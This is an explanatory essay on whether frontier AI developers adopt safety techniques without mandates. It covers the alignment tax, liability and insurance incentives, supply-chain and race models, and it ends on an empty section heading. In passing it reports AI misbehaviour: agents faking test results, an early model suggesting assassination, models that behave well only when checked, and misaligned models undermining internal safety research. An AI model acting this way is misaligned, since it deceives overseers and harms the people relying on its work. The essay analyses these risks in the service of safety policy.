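# Will AI developers use safety techniques that no one requires them to use?

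## Why a safety technique has to be adopted before it helps

AI safety researchers look for ways to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. The safety techniques they develop include training methods, tests for dangerous abilities, monitors that watch a running model, and security measures against theft or tampering. Many of these techniques address misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers.

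Governance, the other main route to safer AI, covers laws, liability, standards, agreements and other constraints from outside the developer. People who want to reduce the risks of AI have limited money and staff, and they disagree about how much should go to each route. Governance scepticism is the view that AI rules are unlikely to arrive in time or to work, and some who hold it conclude that the money and staff should go to technical research.

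### The sceptic's argument and its missing premise

The argument is that funders should back technical work because AI rules are slow to arrive and often weak, while researchers can publish technical results, such as a better training method, without anyone's permission.

Readers of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a 2025 post that argued for the opposite policy, made much of this case in their comments. One reported a common belief that the US Congress would do nothing significant about AI any time soon. Another compared the odds of success. Advocates of regulation would have to out-lobby an industry that was going to raise hundreds of billions of dollars, and to many people a technical solution looked like the better bet. (This commenter still wanted money for both, partly because few people have the skills for both kinds of work.)

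The conclusion does not follow from the three steps alone, because a published method changes nothing in a model whose developer does not use it. The argument also needs the premise that developers will use what researchers find. People on both sides of the funding dispute accept that premise. The commenter who compared the odds wrote that if researchers could solve alignment at a tolerable cost, "the frontier labs will adopt the solution and use it". The post's author agreed that industry would "spontaneously adopt most of the good technical AI safety ideas", even though he had worked on AI legislation with the advocacy group CAIP.

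Developers have a commercial reason to adopt some safety techniques voluntarily. *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that methods for making an AI system do what its user wants also help build a better product, and that companies adopt such methods almost at once. The essay treats this as a danger because the same methods speed up AI development.

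A safety technique helps only if developers use it, and the adoption problem is the objection that they may not. Adoption here means regular use by a developer, not publishing a technique, trying it out or promising to use it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 forum post, states the objection this way: "Safety research without regulation is optional." The post also argues that new techniques could even raise the overall risk, because cautious companies would adopt them and slow down while reckless companies ignored them and took the lead. This stronger claim assumes that safeguards slow developers down a good deal, which the post concedes is perhaps its weakest assumption. The simpler objection doesn't need that assumption, because an unused technique provides no benefit even if it does no harm.

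### From discovery to lasting use

A safety technique does all the good it could only if six things happen. Someone must discover it. The developer must know about it, have the resources to use it, and choose it. The developer must then apply it to all the relevant systems and keep using it when it becomes burdensome.

Some safety techniques do not exist yet. The standard way to make a language model helpful relies on people comparing its answers and marking the better ones. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, observed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that this method is no longer enough once models do tasks whose results people struggle to judge. Developers would then want AI systems to help with the judging. When he wrote, shortly after the release of ChatGPT, the tools for doing that well were still under development.

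Other techniques are known only inside one company, so its rivals cannot use them. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites current and former employees of frontier developers who say that some safety research stays unpublished, in some cases because of worries about public relations. The evidence is anecdotal, and the post includes more innocent possible explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper and the fear that the results would help people do harm.

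Suppose a safeguard works by having the model write two answers and discarding the worse one. Every reply then takes twice as much computing. A developer whose customers can easily switch to a competitor may be unable to afford that, even if its staff like the method.

A developer may also know about a technique, have the money for it, and still not choose it. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Work on reducing risks became harder to prioritise when it was unclear whose job it was or when teams wanted different things. Under those conditions, a safeguard can go unused indefinitely even if developers think it is a good idea.

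A technique that a developer has adopted can also fail to help because of incomplete coverage. Coverage is the share of the developer's models and activities to which it applies the technique. For example, a company might test every model carefully before public release but let its own engineers use the next, untested model for months to write research code. The company has adopted testing, but the untested model may be its riskiest.

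Finally, a developer can drop a safeguard or reserve the right to do so. Several companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), OpenAI's framework calls for an assessment of competitive dynamics, which makes the company more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities. This provision doesn't remove any safeguard by itself, but it gives the company a stated reason to loosen one in response to its competitors' actions.

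The more conditions have to hold, the less likely it is that all of them will. If each of the six conditions had a 90 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all six would hold only about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). The real conditions are surely not independent, since a company that cares enough to choose a technique is also more likely to keep it. The true figure could be well above or below 53 percent, and it will differ from one technique to another.

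Few people have estimated how much AI risk comes from safety techniques going unused. In *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (2021), Buck Shlegeris guessed that "maybe 30%" of the risk of AI accidents came from cases where researchers more or less solve alignment in time but the relevant companies do not use the solution. Shlegeris was a founder-level figure at Redwood, a non-profit that develops safety techniques for others to use, and he gave the number in an online question-and-answer session without a calculation behind it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a more recent and collective statement, holds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Although it is itself a list of research priorities, it also says that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

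### The alignment tax

The extra cost, delay or lost performance of building a safe AI system instead of an unsafe one is often called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, as LessWrong's wiki entry *alignment tax* notes. At the other extreme, making the system safe would eliminate all of its performance, so developers would have to choose between an unsafe system and none.

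Leike divided the tax into three parts. The performance tax is what the model loses in ability. He proposed measuring it as the percentage of extra computing the safer model needs at run time to match the unsafe model on a given task. A model that has to write two answers and keep the better one therefore has a tax of 100 percent. If one task in ten needs four answers and the rest need only one, the average tax is 30 percent (Leike gives 40 because he counts all four answers, not just the three extra ones). The development tax is the cost of researchers, computing and paid human feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a trained model and having one that is safe enough to release.

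The best-documented example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the final training run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations a second.) Staff and human feedback cost more than the computing. Leike's rough guess is that the whole effort cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The delay was about nine months at first and fell to about three once the team could reuse its data and code.

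The performance tax of the new training was small, and for most customers performance improved overall. Scores on several standard tests fell at first, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

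InstructGPT is good evidence that developers will use a cheap technique that improves the product, but weaker evidence that they will use one that restricts it. The InstructGPT models still followed most instructions even when the result could be harmful, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation. As an example of a restrictive technique, Leike described how OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and spread more widely. He warned that this was only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

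The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *alignment tax* summarises two responses to the tax that Christiano distinguished. The first is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to accept the tax or by helping a group of them coordinate so that all accept it together. The second is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding less burdensome ways to align the kinds that developers already build.

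Shlegeris offered a simple model in which both responses have a place. A company builds aligned systems if the pressure on it to use reliable techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. Pressure can come from the company's leaders, employees, investors, customers and regulators. Besides adding computing costs, a technique might require code in a programming language that few machine-learning engineers use, a much more complicated process, or an independent team of testers whose objections the company has to take seriously. Redwood chose to work on the inconvenience. It planned to try techniques at small scale and fix the practical problems, so that a large company could adopt them with little effort.

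Shlegeris is an unusual source of support for the sceptic. He preferred technical work because it seemed "relatively tractable", but he counted getting companies to use the results as part of the task.

### Mandates, incentives and voluntary choice

Where some tax remains, a developer may accept it because of a mandate, because of an incentive, or voluntarily. A mandate is a legal requirement to use a measure or reach a standard. An incentive is an outside reward or penalty that makes the measure worth using without requiring it, such as the lawsuits a company expects from victims. A choice is voluntary when the developer uses the technique without either, because its leaders think it right or because it makes the product better.

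Policies can mix these. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses a law that would require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophic risks. The insurers, who would have to pay for a disaster, would then enforce their own minimum safety measures.

Voluntary choice is also harder to identify than it sounds. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a law paper, allows that companies may have some profit motive for safety if the market demands it or if they fear costly regulation. A company that adopts a safeguard in order to head off a law has broken no rule and obeyed none, yet it might not have acted if a law had been out of the question. Anyone who cites such a case to show that governance is unnecessary has to rule that out. (Whether technical work and governance need each other more generally is a separate matter.)

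The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without a legal requirement, though there is limited evidence on how well the measures work over the long term. The report also gives a reason to expect too little voluntary adoption, since much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the company and its customers.

### Why developers leave techniques unused

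The idea of an alignment tax suggests that developers don't adopt safety techniques because of their cost, which is a common explanation. In *The Perils of Agency*, 22 of the 35 developers said safeguards add to engineering costs. If cost is the only obstacle, cheaper techniques will remove it, and the sceptic's research programme is the right remedy.

In cases of neglect, the technique is affordable and nobody objects to it, but nobody has made it their job. Shlegeris said in 2021 that he would be "kind of surprised" if companies failed in this way, because he thought outsiders could persuade almost any existing developer to take fairly easy steps. Making a neglected technique cheaper will not get it adopted. Someone needs the responsibility for adopting it and a reason to act, which a manager, a customer or a law could supply.

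Engineers may also doubt that a technique works or that the danger it guards against is real. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a 2022 post, notes that the chance that a precaution will prove unnecessary seems larger before an accident than after one. Doubters are sometimes right. The same post describes a sceptical view of training from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, according to which it provides no safety worth mentioning and would stop working in much more capable models. A developer makes no mistake by declining to use an ineffective technique, and a law that forced everyone to use it would waste effort. Resolving these doubts requires better evidence, which is again a job for researchers.

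When developers don't adopt a safety technique, the hardest cause for research to remove is a conflict with their other aims. Of the 35 developers, 12 described a trade-off between safeguards and the performance of their agents. Many of the safeguards restricted the agent's tools, access to data, or actions. For example, an agent that cannot open a customer's files will not leak them, but it also cannot do much of the customer's work. Engineers can sometimes design around such a conflict. When they can't, adoption depends on whether the developer values the safety more than the lost usefulness, which a better paper will not settle.

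These causes look alike from outside. Suppose a company does not run a monitor on the agents its own staff use. Halving the computing bill may be enough if the bill is the obstacle, but it won't help if no team is responsible for the monitor. If engineers expect a flood of false alarms, a careful trial could win them over. If the monitor would delay a product that the company's leaders have promised for next month, they might leave it off even if it worked perfectly. The company's own explanation is useful but not decisive, because people who would rather not pay for a safeguard also have a motive to doubt that it works.

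## What a developer gains by preventing misalignment

An AI system that pursues the wrong goals can harm the company that built it as well as other people. The developer's own stake in preventing misalignment is the harm it would suffer itself. The harm to other people is an externality, meaning that the developer does not bear it. Anyone who expects developers to adopt safety techniques voluntarily is assuming that their own stake is large, and there are good reasons to think it often is.

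### Losses that fall on the developer

A developer can lose business customers to a competitor if its AI agent deletes the wrong files or fakes a test result to make its code seem to run. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising how safety-minded it is. Investors react to failures too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error, although an error in an advertisement is about the easiest kind for investors to notice.

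A developer also relies on its own models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour inside the company "could undermine that work" or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Anthropic would suffer much of that harm first, so it has a reason to prevent misalignment even if no outsider ever finds out.

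A serious accident would bring lawsuits, regulators and delay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus lists liability, regulatory costs and lost customer trust among the possible consequences. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called misbehaving models "a real investment risk", which grows as agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. Developers can evidently pay heavily for harm when the victims know whom to sue. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, mentions a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, unrelated to misalignment, that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover.

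A catastrophe could destroy the developer's entire value to its owners. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic. If a catastrophe would wipe that out, reducing the probability of one by a percentage point is worth about $9.7 billion to the owners. The people in charge would suffer as well, and some of them take the danger seriously. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

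A prospectus is weak evidence of what managers care about, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. Their actions are better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The victims of such a weapon would mostly be strangers to the company. Sellers (2026) reported at the end of November, in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. A company that thought voluntary incentives were enough, for itself and for its rivals, would have little reason to ask for such checks, unless it hoped they would burden its competitors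 more.

### Techniques that pay for themselves

An alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax, is a technique that helps to align AI and also raises the developer's profits, usually within about a year. Even a developer that cares nothing about accidents will adopt such a technique.

Training on human feedback is the historical example of a safety technique that benefits the developer. It made InstructGPT a better product, and such training can also remove behaviour that would put customers off. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained purely to be helpful, found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to schools and banks. The company used human feedback to train such behaviour away before the public release.

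Other safety techniques may also benefit the developers that use them. Interpretability tools, which let engineers inspect what happens inside a model, can help them fix ordinary bugs as well as catch deception. The company Elicit builds its AI research assistant out of small steps that people can check, because its users stake their reputations on the answers.

However, customers can reward only the behaviour they see. Some critics argue that training on human feedback hides alignment failures instead of removing them, because raters favour answers that look good. Defenders reply that current models behave better with this training than they would without it. Both may be right, in which case customers have rewarded developers for making models behave well on ordinary requests, but not when nobody is checking.

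A commenter on the LessWrong post *the case for a negative alignment tax* argued that safety work may make AI more useful on average even though the nearest safe version of a world-changing AI is harder to build than the nearest dangerous one. A developer could adopt dozens of cheap improvements that pay for themselves and still skip the one expensive measure that a very capable model needs. A developer that discovers a safety technique that also makes its AI more useful has a reason to keep it secret, because it gives the company an edge.

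### The adoption condition

If a measure does not pay for itself, the developer has to compare its cost with the losses it would avoid. In the simplest model, a developer adopts a measure if

(reduction in accident probability) × (total harm) × (share borne by the developer) > cost

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a $40 million safety measure would make it 2 percentage points less likely. Society would gain $200 million on average from the measure (0.02 × $10 billion), which is five times the cost. A developer that would bear 10 percent of the harm would gain only $20 million, which is less than the measure costs, so it declines to use it.

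The developer would adopt the measure if researchers brought the cost below $20 million, which they might, or if its share rose above 20 percent, which a liability law might achieve. It would also adopt a measure that cost the same but cut the risk by more than 4 percentage points. If the original measure also brought in $25 million of extra revenue, the net cost would be $15 million and the developer would adopt it.

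If a measure's benefit to society is $200 million and the developer receives 10 percent of it, the measure is worth buying for society but not for the developer when it costs between $20 million and $200 million. Research can lower a particular measure's cost below that range, but the range narrows only if the developer receives a larger share of the benefit.

The cost includes lost sales as well as engineers' salaries. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes, that holding a model back for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position. How much it hurts depends on what rivals do, which is the subject of race models. The developer also has to estimate how much the measure would reduce the risk. An optimist who expects a reduction of only half a percentage point will value the measure at $5 million, not $20 million.

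### Who pays for safety in the AI supply chain

Developers often sell access to their models to other businesses, which build products with them and deal with the public. The adoption condition leaves this out, because it treats the developer as a single company facing its own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a mathematical model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency bears any fine or damage to its reputation, and the provider suffers no direct harm.

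The companies make their decisions in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do. This benefits all the firms.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for. This benefits only that firm.
4. The firms decide how much to produce.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps. A firm's cost of producing one unit, including the cost of accidents, is

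c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, the penalty for imperfect training is b, and β measures how quickly more data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the firm's task less well than the firm's own data does.

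Each firm turns out to have a target for total safety training. It adds to what the provider has done until it reaches the target, which is

(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of one piece of training data and A is the amount by which the firm's profit falls when its unit cost rises.

Competition affects the target through A. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from other agencies. The agency gains those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Each firm therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The difference depends on the number of firms, m, and the similarity of their products, γ, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). In Tsoy's formulas, A for a single firm is (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ) times A for the industry. With five firms, γ = 0.5 and β = 1, that factor is 2.33,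 and each firm's target is about 53 percent above the level that is best for the industry.

The public may still want more safety than the firms aim for. With the same numbers, the firms' target is about 3 percent below the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefits, a calculation that leaves out the direct harm accidents do to consumers. More competition does not always help, because adding firms reduces each one's sales and therefore its safety target, although when there are many firms the provider's spending can make up for this.

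The provider's incentives are weaker. It gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model, and bargaining gives it only part of what the extra safety is worth to the firms. If the fee is a flat subscription and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider gets half. With ρ = 0.5, it then does only a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry, if the firms are still adding their own. The firms would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone.

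As long as the firms keep adding their own training, the provider's shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because every firm still reaches its target. The products become less safe when the best level of provider training is higher than any firm would aim for on its own.

Tsoy also considers a law that makes the provider liable for accidents. If the law only shifts some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety spending does not change. Spending can rise if the law adds liability for harm that nobody in the supply chain was paying for. The relevant share in the adoption condition is therefore the one that the provider and its customers bear together. Companies can divide that share among themselves by contract. Sellers notes, for example, that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are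 promises to cover another party's losses whatever the amount.

Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so they are the ones that may underinvest. But the model covers everyday errors such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophes, and its results come from assumptions about costs and demand rather than data on real firms.

### Where the own stake is weakest

In theory, full liability would close the gap. If a developer always paid for all the harm it caused, and its managers were rational and well informed, it would take every precaution whose benefit to society exceeded its cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* starts from this ideal case and lists the ways reality departs from it. Markets give companies much of the incentive that liability would to prevent small accidents and accidents that hurt their customers, but the least incentive to prevent catastrophes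 that hurt outsiders.

A developer gains less from preventing some harms because they are spread across so many people that nobody sues. If a misaligned assistant costs 50 million people $20 each, the total is $1 billion, but no single victim would hire a lawyer over $20, though courts sometimes let victims combine such claims. A developer also gains less from preventing losses that are far in the future. A company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year treats a loss ten years away as if it were 39 percent of its real size.

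Other harms are hard to trace. Suppose faulty code brings down a hospital's computers, and any of several AI models could have written it. The victims may never prove which one did. If a developer would have to pay for 40 percent of the harm, but victims can identify the developer in only one case in four, it expects to pay for 10 percent.

A company can also cause more harm than it could pay for, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. A start-up with $5 billion in assets that does $1 trillion of harm can pay for only half of one percent of it. The start-up also has no financial reason to make such an accident less severe, since limiting the damage to $1 trillion instead of $5 trillion would save it nothing. A larger company could pay for more of the harm, but Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is based on the future profits investors expect, and much of that value would vanish in the accident,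 before the victims could collect. A government might also rescue a developer that it considered too important to fail, which would further reduce what the developer stands to lose.

Part of the damage from a developer's accident would fall on its rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, which Ortutay quotes, that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for the whole industry. Anthropic therefore has a reason to want its competitors to be careful, but a careless competitor would bear only part of the damage it caused.

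Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about risks to their investment, so the imbalance doesn't prove that Anthropic is indifferent to other people. Still, the company's future owners will get a detailed account of only the risks to investors.

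Even a company that would bear much of the harm from misalignment may act as if it would bear little when its managers profit from short-term growth. Suppose the developer in the earlier example would bear 30 percent of the harm. The measure is then worth $60 million to the company and costs $40 million, so the company should buy it. But if the 2-point reduction in risk is spread evenly over ten years, and the manager who controls the budget expects to leave after two, only 0.4 points of the reduction, worth $12 million, come during the manager's tenure, while the whole cost comes out of this year's results.

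### The case for compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover damages that it could otherwise avoid paying through bankruptcy. If a law requires the coverage, an insurer has to pay the victims and will charge the developer for the risk every year. In the example, an insurer responsible for the whole $10 billion would save $200 million on average if the developer adopted the $40 million measure. If the insurer passed on more than a fifth of that saving through lower premiums, the developer would save more than it spent on the measure. Because the premium is part of this year's budget, even a manager who ignores an accident that may be ten years away would notice it.

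Insurance can also make a developer less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, by monitoring the customer, and by refusing to cover companies that do not meet their standards. As *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains, coverage makes an industry safer only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. They have not always done so. Some insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, and some have encouraged superficial compliance.

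Cristian Trout, who wrote that article, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject. He favours a narrow insurance mandate that covers catastrophes but not routine losses. A single specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, which would ideally own it together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to monitor them. The law would bar pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

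Insurers, however, are pulling back from covering AI risks. In August 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described them as apparently preparing to exclude these risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures to build up a market for AI insurance in the United States.

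Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A law could still require developers to carry insurance up to some limit, which would make more money available to victims than a developer could pay alone. But insurance can't compensate anyone for a disaster that has no survivors, and governance sceptics doubt that legislatures will pass such a law in time.

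## Models of how competition changes spending on safety

In the adoption condition, the cost of a safety measure is a fixed number. In a race, that cost depends on how careful the developer's rivals are, and the same is true for each rival. Game theorists analyze such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own choice.

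### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn uniformly from 0 to µ, so when µ is large, skill matters more than skipping precautions.

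In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ / (en)

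or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and 80 percent do. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The model leaves out research on safety techniques, but this is easy to add. If a new technique halves the alignment tax, the score becomes c − s/2. Teams then gain half as much by cutting corners, and the same calculation shows that the five teams double their safety level from 0.2 to 0.4. Technical research therefore helps even in a race, although 60 percent of these races still end in disaster.

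### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to drop enough precautions to overtake. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

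| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The comparison between private and public information depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so it does not establish that developers should keep their progress secret. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces that assumption with a contest in which luck also matters, and applies the model to rival states. In this model, public information leads some rivals to discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and drastically reduce safety. Public information is riskier than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

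### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the probability of disaster is 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

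Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached a more general result that having more competitors can reduce recklessness. In his model, players decide how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and a catastrophe happens if the loosest choice crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is stricter than the most reckless one loses competitive strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level, which depends only on the preferences of the player who most wants to win. Recklessness is greatest with two players, because in a larger field a little extra strength is less likely to decide the winner. This holds only if the prize is fairly small. In Polborn's formula, adding a third player makes recklessness more attractive if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from a catastrophe.

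Polborn also co-wrote a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Its model assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the technology to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate". Below the critical number, giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger, because firms spend some of those resources on safety.

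*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for the effect. In Gan's model, companies choose how much of their computing to spend on making models more capable, and arriving earlier improves their odds of winning a commercial prize. With two companies, they spend 11 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three companies the figures are 50 and 75 percent, and with four they are 95 and 81 percent. Gan fitted the model to a scenario in which three companies race at a 75 percent risk, so the numbers illustrate the direction of the effect but don't estimate the actual danger.

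These models give different results because their assumptions differ about where the danger comes from and how much winning is worth. Nobody can say from theory alone whether merging two frontier developers would make AI safer.

### When safety gets more expensive as AI improves

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a gift of nature. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer that spends Xp on performance and Xs on safety gets

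performance p = B × Xp^β

safety s = A × Xs^α / p^θ

Here A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with computing. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax", another name for the alignment tax. θ can also be negative if customers will accept only a safe system, as may be true of self-driving cars.

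A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and s is its odds of not causing a disaster. For example, odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90 percent chance of not causing one. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

Suppose computing becomes cheaper and a developer buys twice as much for both safety and performance. This multiplies its odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 0.5, a 90 percent chance of safety rises to about 91 percent. If θ is 2, it falls to 86 percent, because the extra safety spending doesn't fully offset the difficulty that the extra performance adds. The odds stay the same when θ = α/β. Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold in a race between identical developers, where more expensive computing makes the outcome safer if θ is above α/β and more dangerous if it is below.

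This condition also matters for the sceptic's programme. A new technique that doubles the odds of safety raises A, but if θ stays at 2, doubling computing twice cancels the gain. Researchers would do more lasting good by finding techniques whose cost does not grow with the model's ability, because these would lower θ.

### Helping one developer win

A government or a computing company could give one developer cheaper computing than its rivals. According to Jensen and colleagues, a large enough subsidy can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as desired, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend on safety instead of performance. This assumes that performance is useful only for beating rivals. A developer that profits from better performance even without rivals would keep spending on it.

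Smaller subsidies can backfire. If safety gets much more expensive as performance rises (high θ), subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing the laggard. A longer lead relieves the pressure on the leader, while a stronger laggard narrows the gap and leads both to take more risks. At the highest values of θ in one example, however, giving no subsidy was best. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidizing the laggard is better, because a subsidy for the leader pushes the laggard to take risks.

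The effect of subsidizing the more cautious developer depends on why it is cautious. It may be cautious because it believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety takes almost no effort, helping the cautious developer is the better choice. If the two developers' beliefs differ only moderately, the subsidy can do harm by pushing the rival to skimp on safety to keep up.

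A developer may instead be cautious because it would lose more in a disaster. Subsidising its less cautious rival is then often better, because a lead lets the rival take more care, while the cautious developer will cut few corners even when it is behind. Investing in the most careful company to make AI safer is similar to giving it a modest subsidy, which is the least reliable kind of subsidy in this model.

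Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations exactly, so they computed the equilibrium for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. Their results are therefore patterns they observed, which they have not proved. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, concludes that changing prices does not look especially promising. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, but it is an incentive that someone outside the developer has to offer.

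### When competition does not reduce safety

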